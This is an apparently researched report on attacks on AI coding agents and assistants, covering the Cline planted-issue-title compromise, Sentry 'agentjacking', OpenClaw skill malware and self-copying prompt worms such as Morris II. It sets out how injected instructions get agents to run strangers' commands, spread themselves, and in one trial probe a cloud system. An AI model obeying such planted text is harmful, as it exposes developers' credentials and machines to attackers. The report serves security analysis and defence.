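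Unlike Copilot in EchoLeak, the assistants also gave the attacker no new access, because the malware was already running with the programmer's permissions and could open the same files. McCarty points out that an ordinary search command would have worked, and suspects that the AI part was a test or a proof of concept.

Wiz sees two possible reasons for using an assistant anyway. Instructions in English are flexible, and an unfamiliar method may get past security software that looks for known malicious code. But the method was less reliable, because it depended on a working installation, a paid account and a model that would follow the instructions. Unlike attackers who run their own agents, this attacker didn't need an AI account, because the malware used the victims' accounts.

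The poor results may be due more to this attempt than to the method. All four wordings described files mainly by name or type, and a search command already finds files that way well. A model can also read a document and judge whether it is worth stealing, but the attacker didn't use that ability. Defenders also can't rely much on Claude's refusals, which varied a lot with a few changes in wording. It would be more dependable to make the permission questions harder for another program to turn off, or to stop the malware from running at all.

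### From one laptop to a company's cloud

One of the stolen GitHub tokens belonged to an employee of a company that Google's incident responders later helped. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) attributes the attack that followed to a group Google tracks as UNC6426. The attack is a case of lateral movement, in which an intruder goes from one compromised system to others connected to it.

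The employee opened a code editor, and its Nx Console extension triggered an update. The malware took the employee's GitHub token and published it. An unidentified group used the token to enter the company's GitHub account the same day. Two days later, UNC6426 began searching that account with a tool that extracts credentials from automated build systems, and obtained the credentials of a service account (an account that software uses).

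The company used GitHub to install new versions of its software on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, so AWS accepted requests from GitHub without a stored password. UNC6426 used the service account to get temporary AWS credentials this way. The credentials belonged to a role that was meant to install software but could also create other roles. Less than 72 hours after the token was stolen, the group created a role with full administrator rights.

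UNC6426 used those rights to copy files from the company's storage, shut down servers and databases that were in use, and decrypt application keys. It also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company noticed the attack three days after the first infection and quickly removed the intruders.

In its diagram of the attack, Google shows an AI tool helping the malware identify files of interest, but in the text it reports only that the malware tried to use one. The malware's ordinary code took GitHub tokens directly, so the takeover would probably have happened even on a machine with no AI assistant. The AWS role's excessive permissions contributed more to the damage than the AI tool did. Google concludes that if the role had not had a standing right to create administrators, the attackers' path would have been much slower or blocked.

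### Start-up settings instead of prompts

By the spring of 2026, other attackers had found a more reliable way to use coding assistants, without sending any request to a model. Wiz's *Supply Chain Campaign Targets SAP npm Packages with Credential-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes an operation that its makers named "Mini Shai Hulud", after earlier attacks on npm in the autumn of 2025. On 29 April, Wiz reported malicious versions of four npm packages that programmers use with software from the German company SAP. Wiz attributes them with high confidence to the criminal group TeamPCP, because the malware encrypted stolen data with the same key as the group's earlier attacks.

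Like the Nx malware, this program collected credentials and uploaded them to GitHub, and it could also spread. When it found only the temporary GitHub token given to an automated build, it added files to the repository being built, including settings for Claude Code and VS Code. Claude Code lets a project specify commands that run at the start of each session, for instance to set up the programmer's tools. The planted settings used this feature to run the malware whenever someone opened the project in Claude Code, and a similar entry did the same in VS Code.

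Claude Code's ordinary software, not the model, reads the settings and runs the command, so the model has no chance to refuse, however well it resists jailbreaks or planted instructions. The start-up command is a conventional form of persistence, placed here in a coding assistant's project settings. It runs every time, provided that the user lets those settings take effect, whereas the Nx attacker had got a result from the assistants in a minority of cases.

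A much larger wave began on 11 May. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* (2026) counts more than 170 affected packages on npm and PyPI, the equivalent registry for the Python language. They included packages from the French AI company Mistral and from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes. As before, the malware added itself to the settings of Claude Code and VS Code, so it ran again after a restart. Expel also found that it made unauthorised changes to code under an author name imitating Claude's. A reviewer could easily overlook such a change in a project where Claude regularly contributes code.

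This wave also reached Nx. After the 2025 attack, the project had stopped using long-lived npm tokens and started requiring a person to approve each release of its npm packages. But on 11 May, one contributor's computer installed a malicious TanStack package during routine work. According to *Postmortem* (Hsu, 2026), attackers published a malicious version of Nx Console on 18 May, and it was available for 39 minutes. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, cites press reports that link the release to credentials stolen in the TanStack wave.

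On 19 May GitHub disclosed that thieves had copied about 3,800 of its internal repositories after an employee installed a malicious VS Code extension. GitHub did not name the extension. According to Kurmi (2026), the chief executive of Nx confirmed that his company was working with GitHub and Microsoft on the effects of the bad release, and said it may have been installed more than 6,000 times. Microsoft had first counted 28 installations. TeamPCP tried to sell the GitHub data. These accounts give no sign that an AI model made any of the decisions.

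### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 intruders took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) calls it the biggest hack in cryptocurrency history and attributes it to North Koreans. According to a column by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook (2026) on the South Korean news site inews24, Binance first said that the attackers had compromised an engineer's laptop and exploited weaknesses in the system that approves transactions, but had not obtained the private keys that control the funds.

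On 2 November, before anyone had confirmed that AI was involved, Lee warned that a system that checks only who has logged in will not detect an attacker misusing a company's own AI agent.

Binance gave a fuller account within days, describing months of preparation, including sham job interviews, and the hijacking of an AI tool. In his headline, *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, Landymore (2026) blames employees who wrote software by describing to an AI what they wanted. That overstates the role of one step in a long operation.

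Ori Segal, a security executive, makes a narrower claim in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026). He argues that the only new element was the hijacked tool, which was one of Binance's own, and that the other steps did not require AI. He sees the victim's use of AI, rather than the attacker's, as the change.

An earlier theft supports Segal's view of the other steps. In 2025 a group that Google calls UNC4899, and links to North Korea with moderate confidence, approached a developer at another cryptocurrency organisation with a supposed open-source project. The developer downloaded the project and moved it to a work computer, where it installed malware. The group then got into the company's cloud systems, reset the passwords of several valuable accounts and withdrew several million dollars. The developer had opened the files in an AI-assisted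 code editor, but Google's account does not describe the assistant being hijacked.

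## The Cline attack: a planted issue title that led to an unwanted agent on developers' machines

Six months after the Nx attack, an intruder got into the release system of Cline, an open-source coding assistant with about five million installations. The intruder very probably got in through another planted issue title, this time one read by a language model. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers had assigned an AI agent to sort the bug reports that people post on its GitHub page. On 17 February 2026, somebody released an altered version of Cline's command-line program that installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers without asking them.

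The victims of this supply-chain attack ran the normal installation command, and the npm registry delivered a package under Cline's real name. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the program inside was identical to the previous release. The intruder had added one line to the package's settings, a command that npm ran at the end of the installation. The intruder didn't have to deceive the victims individually, because they already trusted Cline.

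The altered package was available for about eight hours. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity, a company that monitors npm, counted roughly 4,000 downloads. StepSecurity had detected the release within 14 minutes, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. The same entry quotes Socket, another security company, as saying that the package usually gets around 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 every eight hours. People therefore seem to have kept installing Cline at the normal rate. Automated systems account for some npm downloads, so the number of people affected was probably below 4,000. Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

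### Thirty-nine days without an answer

Adnan Khan, the researcher who had pointed out the Nx flaw, noticed the danger in Cline's sorting agent within days of its arrival. Khan (2026) writes in *Clinejection* that he reported it on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. He wrote again on 8 January, sent Cline's chief executive a direct message on 18 January, and emailed the security address again on 7 February. He received a ticket number in reply to the last email. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. Cline later told him that its slow response had been "unacceptable".

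### From a bug report to the release system

Anyone with a free GitHub account can file a bug report, which GitHub calls an issue. Each new issue on Cline's page started an automated job in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 examined the issue and wrote a first reply. The job copied the issue's title directly into the model's prompt, so a stranger's text reached the agent without anyone checking it.

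The agent could also run commands, because its maintainers had given it a command line on a temporary machine at GitHub, along with web access and tools for reading and changing files. Khan tested this setup on a copy of Cline's repository, using issue titles to report a missing helper program and ask Claude to install it before it continued sorting. Claude complied every time, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts there were. Programmers routinely install packages, so the request gave Claude no reason to refuse, and Khan needed no jailbreak. A script inside the package ran during installation, before Claude could have inspected it.

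At this point an intruder would have gained little. The job could read Cline's code but not change it, and it held no publishing credentials. The only secret the intruder could reach directly was the key Cline used to pay for Claude. The Nx team had reassured itself about its own title check with similar reasoning.

But the job shared a cache with the rest of the project. GitHub keeps this store of files so that automated jobs can reuse them instead of downloading them again. Any job on a project's main branch can add files to the cache. Ordinary jobs can't overwrite a stored file, but GitHub deletes the least recently used files once the cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. An intruder can therefore fill it with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine files, and add altered files under the same names. GitHub used to delete the excess once a day, but in November 2025 it began to do so immediately,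 which, according to Khan, made the attack much easier. Khan had published a tool, Cacheract, that automates the procedure.

Every night at about 2 a.m. UTC, another job built and published a trial version of Cline. This job loaded ready-made components from the shared store and held credentials for npm and for two catalogues of code-editor extensions. Code hidden in the components would run with access to those credentials and could send them to an attacker. The credentials could also be used to publish the regular version, because the extension catalogues issue credentials for each publisher, npm issues them for each package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both versions.

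A stranger could thus write an issue title and have Cline's publishing credentials by the next morning. Someone who reviewed only the sorting agent's permissions would have missed this, because the danger came from how other jobs used files the agent could write.

### The wrong token

After Khan's article appeared, Cline began replacing its credentials, but somebody deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. The team then checked npm's token page for organisations, which didn't list the exposed token and showed no active ones.

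On 10 February, an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they held working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of the extension catalogues. Khan warned Cline, which replied the next day that it had revoked every earlier token and that an audit had found no unauthorised release. But one npm token still worked, and at 11:26 UTC on 17 February someone used it to publish the altered package. Cline had also told Khan that its rule requiring a maintainer's approval for production releases had reduced the exposure. The rule didn't prevent this release, because the holder of a valid npm token can publish without going through Cline's release process.

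Cline says it successfully replaced its OpenVSX credentials on 9 February, but the anonymous correspondent said on the 10th that the credentials they held still worked, and this conflict remains unresolved. The correspondent was right about npm. If they were also right about OpenVSX, they could briefly have altered the editor extension, which can update automatically. Cline compared every published version of the extension with its own records and found that it had released all of them.

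Cline has since changed how it handles credentials and what its agents can do, and none of these changes requires Claude to become harder to fool. It stopped using long-lived npm tokens, as Nx did after its own attack. Jobs that hold publishing credentials no longer load files from the shared store, and staff must now test that a revoked credential has stopped working. Cline also stopped using the sorting agent, and says any successor will have read-only access and won't be able to run commands.

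### How much is known about the intruder

Cline's post-mortem describes what an attacker "could" have done with the sorting agent but does not state that anyone did it. Khan had found several failed runs of the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February that contained a trace characteristic of his own tool. He thought the sorting agent was the most obvious way in but called the intruder's actual route "unclear".

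*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) provides better evidence. Bargury used Raptor, a security tool built on Claude Code, to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue from 28 January. The issue's title contained an instruction to install a package that would have fetched and run a script from the account that opened the issue. The account's name imitated that of GitHub's own automation, with a lowercase L in place of an i. Five minutes after opening the issue, the account's owner closed it and changed its title to "user error".

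The planted issue's wording closely followed tests that Khan had run in early January on his copy of the repository, which he confirmed to Bargury was public. The intruder probably got the idea from that copy, and can't have got it from Khan's article, which appeared twelve days after the planted issue. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) is wrong to say that someone exploited the flaw eight days after Khan disclosed it, because by 17 February the sorting agent no longer existed, and the person who released the package needed only a token stolen earlier.

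| Claim | Main evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger could get the sorting agent to run commands | Cline's published settings; Khan's tests on a copy | Established |
| Someone tried this on Cline's real repository | The archived title of the issue of 28 January | Established |
| Someone published the altered package with an exposed npm token | Cline's post-mortem | Established |
| Claude obeyed the planted title, and the intruder went on to the nightly job | Traces of Cacheract in the nightly job from 31 January | Very likely |
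| The person who opened the issue also released the package | The order of events; the anonymous message of 10 February | Likely |
| That person was a bug hunter with no criminal aim | The harmless change to the package; the account's earlier activity | Possible |

Bargury is more confident than this about the last two claims. A day before the attack on Cline, the same account had tried to plant a command in a test repository where the software company New Relic had invited bug hunters to look for flaws. This, along with the choice of a legitimate program as payload, suggests to him that the attack was a bug hunter's demonstration. But bug hunters normally report a stolen credential to its owner, and this person used one to install software on strangers' computers. Bargury's report is also inconsistent about whether he recovered the intruder's script, so its confidence ratings call for some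 caution.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can run commands, open files and browse the web. Cline maintains that it "does not pose a security risk", but Snyk, which has a partnership with Cline, considers its broad permissions a risk in themselves. Snyk quotes the researcher Yuval Zacharia, who pointed out that an attacker who can send prompts to an installed agent doesn't need their own malware. Neither Snyk nor Cline reports that the intruder sent OpenClaw any instructions.

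GitHub's advisory rates the incident as low in severity, which fits the damage that Cline found. Bargury objects that "This is as high as it gets". That assessment fits the intruder's access, since the intruder could have used the same token to deliver a program that stole passwords.

### Old weaknesses and a new way in

Khan writes, "The individual components of this attack are not new", and Cline and Snyk agree. Snyk compares the case with a December 2024 attack on Ultralytics, a maker of AI software, in which attackers misused an automated GitHub job to publish malicious packages on the Python registry PyPI, without hijacking any language model. The Nx attacker had stolen a publishing token in a similar way. The attempt on New Relic relied on a command hidden in the name of a branch (a parallel version of the code) and involved no AI agent. If the same person attacked Cline a day later,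 they were probably looking for any automated job that would run a stranger's text, and Cline's happened to contain a model.

Khan nevertheless thinks that agents like this one make release systems much easier to enter. Previously, outsiders had to get code accepted, take over a maintainer's account or find a faulty automated job. Cline compares its own set-up to "giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning access to a command line on the project's machine.

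The Nx case shows that a faulty job without a model can give strangers the same access. Programmers can repair such a job completely, but Cline's agent had no comparable error, since it was meant to read what strangers wrote. Snyk advises developers never to insert issue titles directly into prompts, and likens the practice to SQL injection. That advice helps less than the comparison implies, because an agent that sorts bug reports has to read them somehow, and a planted instruction can work just as well when it arrives through a tool. Taking away the command line, as Khan recommended, prevents Claude from running a stranger's program.

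Khan dates the whole vulnerability to the day Cline introduced the agent. The shared store and the overly powerful credentials were dangerous only if an outsider could run commands inside the project, and the agent made that possible for anyone who could write a persuasive issue title. The older weaknesses then determined how far the intruder got. If the nightly job had not used the shared store, the planted title would probably have exposed only one key, which Cline could have replaced.

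### Agentjacking: the same attack through an error report

In June 2026 researchers used a similar method on developers' own coding agents. Tenet Security, which sells protection for agents, called it "agentjacking". The attack went through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from websites and applications. A site's public code contains a key that lets visitors' browsers report errors to Sentry. Anyone can use the key to submit errors, though not to read them, so an attacker can copy it and send a false report.

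Coding agents can fetch these reports through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. Tenet formatted its false report to look like Sentry's own advice, with a "Resolution" section containing a command (The Hacker News, 2026). When a developer asked an agent to fix unresolved errors, the agent received the planted advice and ran the command with the developer's permissions. This attack doesn't need Cline's shared store or nightly job, because a developer's machine often already holds credentials for code repositories and cloud services. However, the attacker has to wait until a developer asks an agent about the errors.

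Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on a false error. The 2,388 organisations have keys that would accept a planted report, but they are in danger only if they also connect a coding agent to Sentry and let the agent run commands. The figure doesn't show how many do.

The smaller figure is better evidence because these were agents at real companies, including one worth roughly $250 billion. The planted command made the agents download a harmless package from Tenet. HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code* reports that this package looked for credentials, checked the sizes of configuration files and sent a limited summary back to Tenet. Tenet calls this "controlled testing", although the machines belonged to other people. Khan had tested only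 on a copy of Cline's repository.

Tenet's 85% success rate is harder to interpret. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, gives it as the rate across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, while The Hacker News connects it with tests on more than 100 organisations. The figure can't be the share of exposed organisations that Tenet reached, because 100 out of 2,388 is about 4%. Neither article gives the number of attempts, so the rate can't be compared with those from other experiments.

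Tenet also warned the agents in their system prompts not to trust what their tools returned, but the agents still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, one of the researchers, told TechSpective (2026) that an agent treats the planted fix as the conclusion of its own investigation, so a warning about outside material has no effect. That may be right, but Tenet's article offers a simpler explanation, which is that the agents confused data with instructions, a familiar problem. If so, agentjacking is indirect prompt injection through an unfamiliar channel, and Tenet overstates its novelty by calling it a "new class of attack".

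Tenet informed Sentry on 3 June and published its findings six days later. Sentry acknowledged the problem but called it "technically not defensible" on its side. It blocked one specific piece of text from Tenet's test and suggested that model companies filter what reaches their models. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* objects that this block treats only a symptom, and that support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation carry the same risk. Sternberg accepts that Sentry can't see what a customer's agent does with a report. He argues that Anthropic doesn't know each customer's business well enough to tell a legitimate installation from a malicious one. He compares the situation to the early years of cloud computing, before providers and customers had agreed who was responsible for what.

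Sentry has a reasonable case, since a service that gathers errors from the public has to accept text from strangers. It could still make that text look different from its own advice, though a model might follow the planted instruction anyway. The company that uses the agent is in a better position to prevent the attack than either vendor, because it decides which outside services the agent reads and which commands it may run. Tenet's claim that no existing security control notices the attack is too strong. An agent that asks before running each command gives its user a chance to stop the attack, and if the agent works on an isolated machine without credentials, the attack can do little damage. Hackread's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet itself released a free tool for hardening Claude Code and Cursor.

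Another flaw in coding agents, which attackers could exploit without planting instructions, became public in September 2026. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, reports that the company AIR Security found the flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI, and named it Plugin4Shell. These agents can install plugins, and a marketplace can tie each plugin to a version that someone has reviewed. The agents requested the reviewed version but never checked that the code they received matched it. An attacker could therefore run code on a developer's machine without any action by the developer. Vendors can fix this by adding the check.

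## Instructions that spread between agents: the Morris II experiment and OpenClaw

In the Cline attack, the planted issue title had to fool only one agent, and ordinary code carried out the remaining steps. A planted prompt can also spread by itself if it gets an agent to copy it into a message that another agent will read. Researchers compare such prompts to worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next. Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that an assistant could forward a planted message to its user's contacts. In *Here Comes The AI Worm* (2024), Cohen, Bitton and Nassi measured how far such a message could spread. They named their laboratory worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that spread across the early internet in 1988.

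### How Morris II copied itself

The targets were email assistants that use retrieval-augmented generation, as Copilot did in EchoLeak, to find stored messages relevant to what the user is writing. The attacker's email had three working parts: a jailbreak *j* to make the model follow the rest, an instruction *r* to repeat the whole text in its output, and a harmful task *m*, such as listing private details from the user's other emails. If *G* is the model and *p* the stolen details, the prompt copies itself when

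$$G(\text{email}_1 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m)\;\rightarrow\;\text{email}_2 \,\|\, j \,\|\, r \,\|\, m \,\|\, p$$

where ‖ means "followed by". The user then sends the second email, the recipient's assistant stores it, and the cycle starts again the next time that assistant retrieves it.

The team built its own assistant rather than attacking a live product. It filled the assistant's database with 2,000 real emails from 20 employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company whose mail researchers often use, and ran most tests on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. With 20 retrieved emails per task, the whole sequence worked about 20% of the time when the assistant answered an email or improved a draft, so about one outgoing email in five could infect its recipient.

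The attack depended heavily on whether the assistant's search found the planted email. In a test where the assistant retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it found the email 77.1% of the time when the text opened with an encyclopedia paragraph about Enron, but only 19.5% of the time when it opened with general greetings. An attacker who names the target company therefore has a large advantage.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the text would survive repeated copying by passing it through 20 mailboxes in a row, assuming it would be retrieved each time. Copying and theft succeeded more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh mailbox, but their success rates fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth. In a comparison of four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet copied the text almost every time, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's copying rate had dropped to 64% by the end.

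The worm had obvious weaknesses. The stolen details went to the recipient of the user's email, so the attacker could embarrass people but not collect their data. The copied text was also visible in the draft, so a user who read it before sending would probably notice. A worm has to repeat itself, so the team could also build a filter that compares an assistant's output with the emails it has just read. The filter caught every copy in the main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary emails, but the team did not try it against an attacker who knew how it worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats Morris II as evidence that such a worm is feasible, and points out that nobody observed one on public email systems.

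*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that each infected client compromises 20 new ones within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one infection per five emails, infecting 20 clients would take about 100 emails written with the assistant's help, all to people whose own assistants are vulnerable.

### When a prompt spreads and when it dies out

A worm grows only if each infected assistant infects more than one other on average. Epidemiologists call this average the reproduction number, *R*. For an email worm it is roughly

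$$R = n \times a \times p$$

where *n* is the number of different people an infected assistant writes to before someone cleans it, *a* is the share of them who have a vulnerable assistant, and *p* is the chance that one email passes the infection on. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, put the same condition another way: an infected agent has to meet more than 1/*p* others.

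If *p* is 0.2, as in Morris II, and each infected assistant writes to ten people who all have a vulnerable assistant, *R* is 2. One infected assistant leads to two more, then four, then eight, and the tenth generation has 1,024. If only three in ten recipients have such an assistant, *R* is 0.6. A hundred infected assistants then infect 60 others, those infect 36, and the outbreak ends after about 250 cases in total. Even with *R* at 2, about one outbreak in six would die out by chance because the first few assistants infected too few others.

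The text and the model are the same in both cases, and only the number of people with assistants differs, so a worm that fails this year could succeed next year without any improvement. The security writer Daniel Miessler bases a forecast on this in *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, where he imagines an attacker who collects target addresses for months and waits until enough people have AI reading their mail.

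### What OpenClaw can reach

Unlike Morris II, which had to wait for a person to write an email, OpenClaw can wake up on a schedule and act without being asked. OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is the agent that the Cline intruder installed on other people's computers. It is a free program that people run on their own machines with a language model of their choice. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. OpenClaw can access a computer's files and command line, as well as over 50 messaging services. By default, no software outside the model has to approve a tool call.

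OpenClaw keeps its standing instructions in text files, one for the agent's personality and another for its working rules. The agent can edit these files, and the program loads them into the system prompt at the start of each session without checking who wrote them. An instruction planted in one of them therefore has the same authority as the owner's rules and takes effect again after every restart.

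The AI researcher Gary Marcus, an early critic of OpenClaw, called it "basically a weaponized aerosol" and warned that users were giving such agents full access to their passwords and databases (Fortune, 2026).

Users extend OpenClaw with skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with programs, that add abilities such as tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. Anyone can publish a skill on ClawHub, the public marketplace, and an installed skill runs with all the agent's permissions. The owner or the agent installs a skill deliberately and so has already decided to trust it, whereas a planted prompt arrives in material the agent is reading for some other purpose. A malicious skill is therefore a supply-chain attack, like the one on Nx. It can contain instructions that hijack the model, carry conventional malware, or deceive the person who reads its description.

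### The audits of ClawHub

Attackers began targeting OpenClaw users within weeks of its rise. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports at least 14 malicious skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January 2026, most posing as cryptocurrency trading or wallet management tools. By 1 February, researchers had found more than 230 on ClawHub and GitHub, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

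Koi Security then examined all 2,857 skills on ClawHub with the help of an OpenClaw agent and judged 341 of them (12%) malicious (The Hacker News, 2026). Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, adds that 335 of these appeared to come from a single campaign. Their descriptions included instructions to first install another program, which was Atomic Stealer, malware that steals passwords and other data from Macs. These skills worked mainly by fooling people, so a model that ignored every planted instruction would have given little protection.

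Another audit, *ClawdPwned*, found that 49 of 2,556 skills, about 2%, were likely malicious. Since one campaign makes up nearly all of Koi's total, an audit that missed it would produce a much lower figure. The gap may also reflect differences in what each team counted as malicious. Neither percentage measures how many people installed a malicious skill.

The maintainers responded by having VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs, scan every new skill, with the result shown on the skill's page. OpenSourceMalware praised their speed but soon found 37 skills from one account that evaded the scan by keeping the malware on an outside website, so the package itself contained nothing harmful to detect. Unit 42's *OpenClaw’s Skill Marketplace and the Emerging AI Supply Chain Threat* also describes skills that passed automated scans, including some that used agents to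 commit financial fraud. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, added a way for users to report suspicious skills, according to OpenClaw Launchpad's *ClawHub Malicious Skills Report*.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a message board on which AI agents post and reply to each other, opened in January 2026 and had tens of thousands of agents at its peak, many of them running OpenClaw. Agents on the site keep fetching new posts, so any post could carry a planted prompt to every agent that reads it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* cites an assessment that flagged 506 prompt injection attempts in the first 72 hours. Some of them could push an agent to upvote posts, follow accounts or send requests to other software. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* also found posts apparently written to manipulate agents, but could not determine whether people or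 other agents wrote them.

The 506 figure is a count of attempts. It doesn't show how many agents obeyed or whether any passed the text on, which a worm requires.

An ordinary security mistake may have been more dangerous. Moltbook left its database exposed, and the researcher Jameson O'Reilly said that an attacker could have impersonated any agent on the site. Intelligibberish's *Moltbook* (2026) adds that intruders could have changed existing posts until Moltbook went offline to fix the problem. An attacker with that access could have shown a planted prompt to a huge number of agents at once, without needing it to copy itself.

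### Experiments on infection between agents

Much of the earlier work used simple agents. *Cowpox* (2025), for example, used agents that ran on a small model that reads images. It counted an agent as infected if the agent retrieved a harmful image and asked or answered a question in the way the attacker had chosen. The agents in the 2026 experiments are closer to products people use.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues ran unmodified OpenClaw on a private network. An infected agent tried to get another agent to write the attack into its own working rules by sending it a web link, recommending a malicious skill or pasting the text into a chat. The team ran 2,250 trials across five models and three harmful tasks, and 63% succeeded. The skill was the most reliable route, at 82%. Infected agents could try several times and argue with a target that hesitated, so 63% is not the success rate of a single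 message. If 63% held for real encounters, *R* would exceed 1 once each infected agent met two vulnerable ones. In practice, the text degraded as it spread because models reworded it, and the longest chains had five steps. OpenClaw's optional sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the machine, stopped the attack completely. But the controls that would break the cycle were not switched on in any of the public configurations the team examined.

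*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) describes an attack that needed no human action after the first message. The researchers tested three agent programs, which they did not name because the makers were still working on fixes. Each program regularly woke its agent and gave it a file of pending tasks. Once the planted text was in that file, the agent posted it to a shared channel, where the next agent picked it up. The infection travelled three steps within each program and three steps across different programs. When the researchers stopped one agent from sending messages, the text stayed in its files but didn't spread, and when they stopped it from writing files, the text spread but didn't last. Removing both abilities stopped the attack but also removed much of what makes the agent useful. The researchers owned all the accounts, and the two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini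 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were far from the best available in 2026.

Stronger models can be much harder to infect, at least with openly harmful ideas. Papadopoulos and colleagues had six agents work on a shared coding project and gave one of them a system prompt that made it promote an ideology. They developed these prompts by having a model repeatedly rewrite the ones that spread best. A call for AI systems to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more widely. In one of 20 trials of the AI supremacy prompt on Gemini, infected agents sent commands to probe the cloud system they were running on.

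The same team then had agents meet in pairs and wiped their working text between meetings, so that only saved files could carry the idea. Some ideas survived ten steps. In other chains the message changed as agents passed it on; for example, a doctrine of American dominance turned into respect for a type of computer hardware. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune, whereas Tenet's warning had no effect on agentjacking. One possible reason is that an agent can recognise a stranger's appeal to spread an ideology more easily than a false repair instruction in an error report.

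*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studied agents that had no direct contact with each other. Each assistant ran on OpenClaw, had its own private memory and worked for one simulated person. These people interacted only by exchanging files. A planted document got an assistant to remember an attacker's goal and to send every file it later wrote to the attacker's web service. The service put a fresh copy of the attack into each file and sent it back, which solved the problem of rewording. Sending the files to the service also let the attacker read them, which Morris II could not do.

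| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal (groups of 3 to 12) | Runs in which a chain reached four assistants | Assistants infected in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 60–80% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 77–97% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 90–100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 90–100% |

In the groups of 30, each assistant infected early on passed the attack to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others, and *R* fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Cases grew steadily rather than doubling at each step, because most assistants rarely encountered an infected file. More than half of the infected assistants infected nobody. In one run, a single file caused 22 of the 30 infections and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after the first. Clearing an assistant's memory would not have ended that outbreak, because the file could reinfect the assistant.

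The conditions favoured the attacker. All assistants in a group used the same model, and the researchers tuned the attack separately for each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped trying to infect Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. If an employer blocked uploads to unknown addresses, the assistants could not use the attacker's web service and would have to copy the text from memory, which they do less accurately.

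### No confirmed outbreak so far

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a self-copying prompt has spread between agents outside a test. The closest reported case is one that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September. According to Cross's *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (2026), OpenAI had found such prompts in simulated environments and saw no effect outside them. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that GPT-Red, an agent that OpenAI trains to attack its own models, produced the prompts in June, and that OpenAI had given it the goal of making a model repeat the injected text.

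In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training session. Hidden text in the email requested a reply in Spanish that quoted the entire message, supposedly to help a scheduling system. The assistant complied, so its answer carried the same request to the next reader. Morris II had needed a jailbreak to get its text copied, but this attack did not, because people often quote emails and no model has a reason to refuse. In another example, a false system warning in a dataset got the agent to delete the report it was writing and save a copy of the attack in a file. Both attacks were on GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, but a more complicated attack through Slack messages worked on GPT-5.5.

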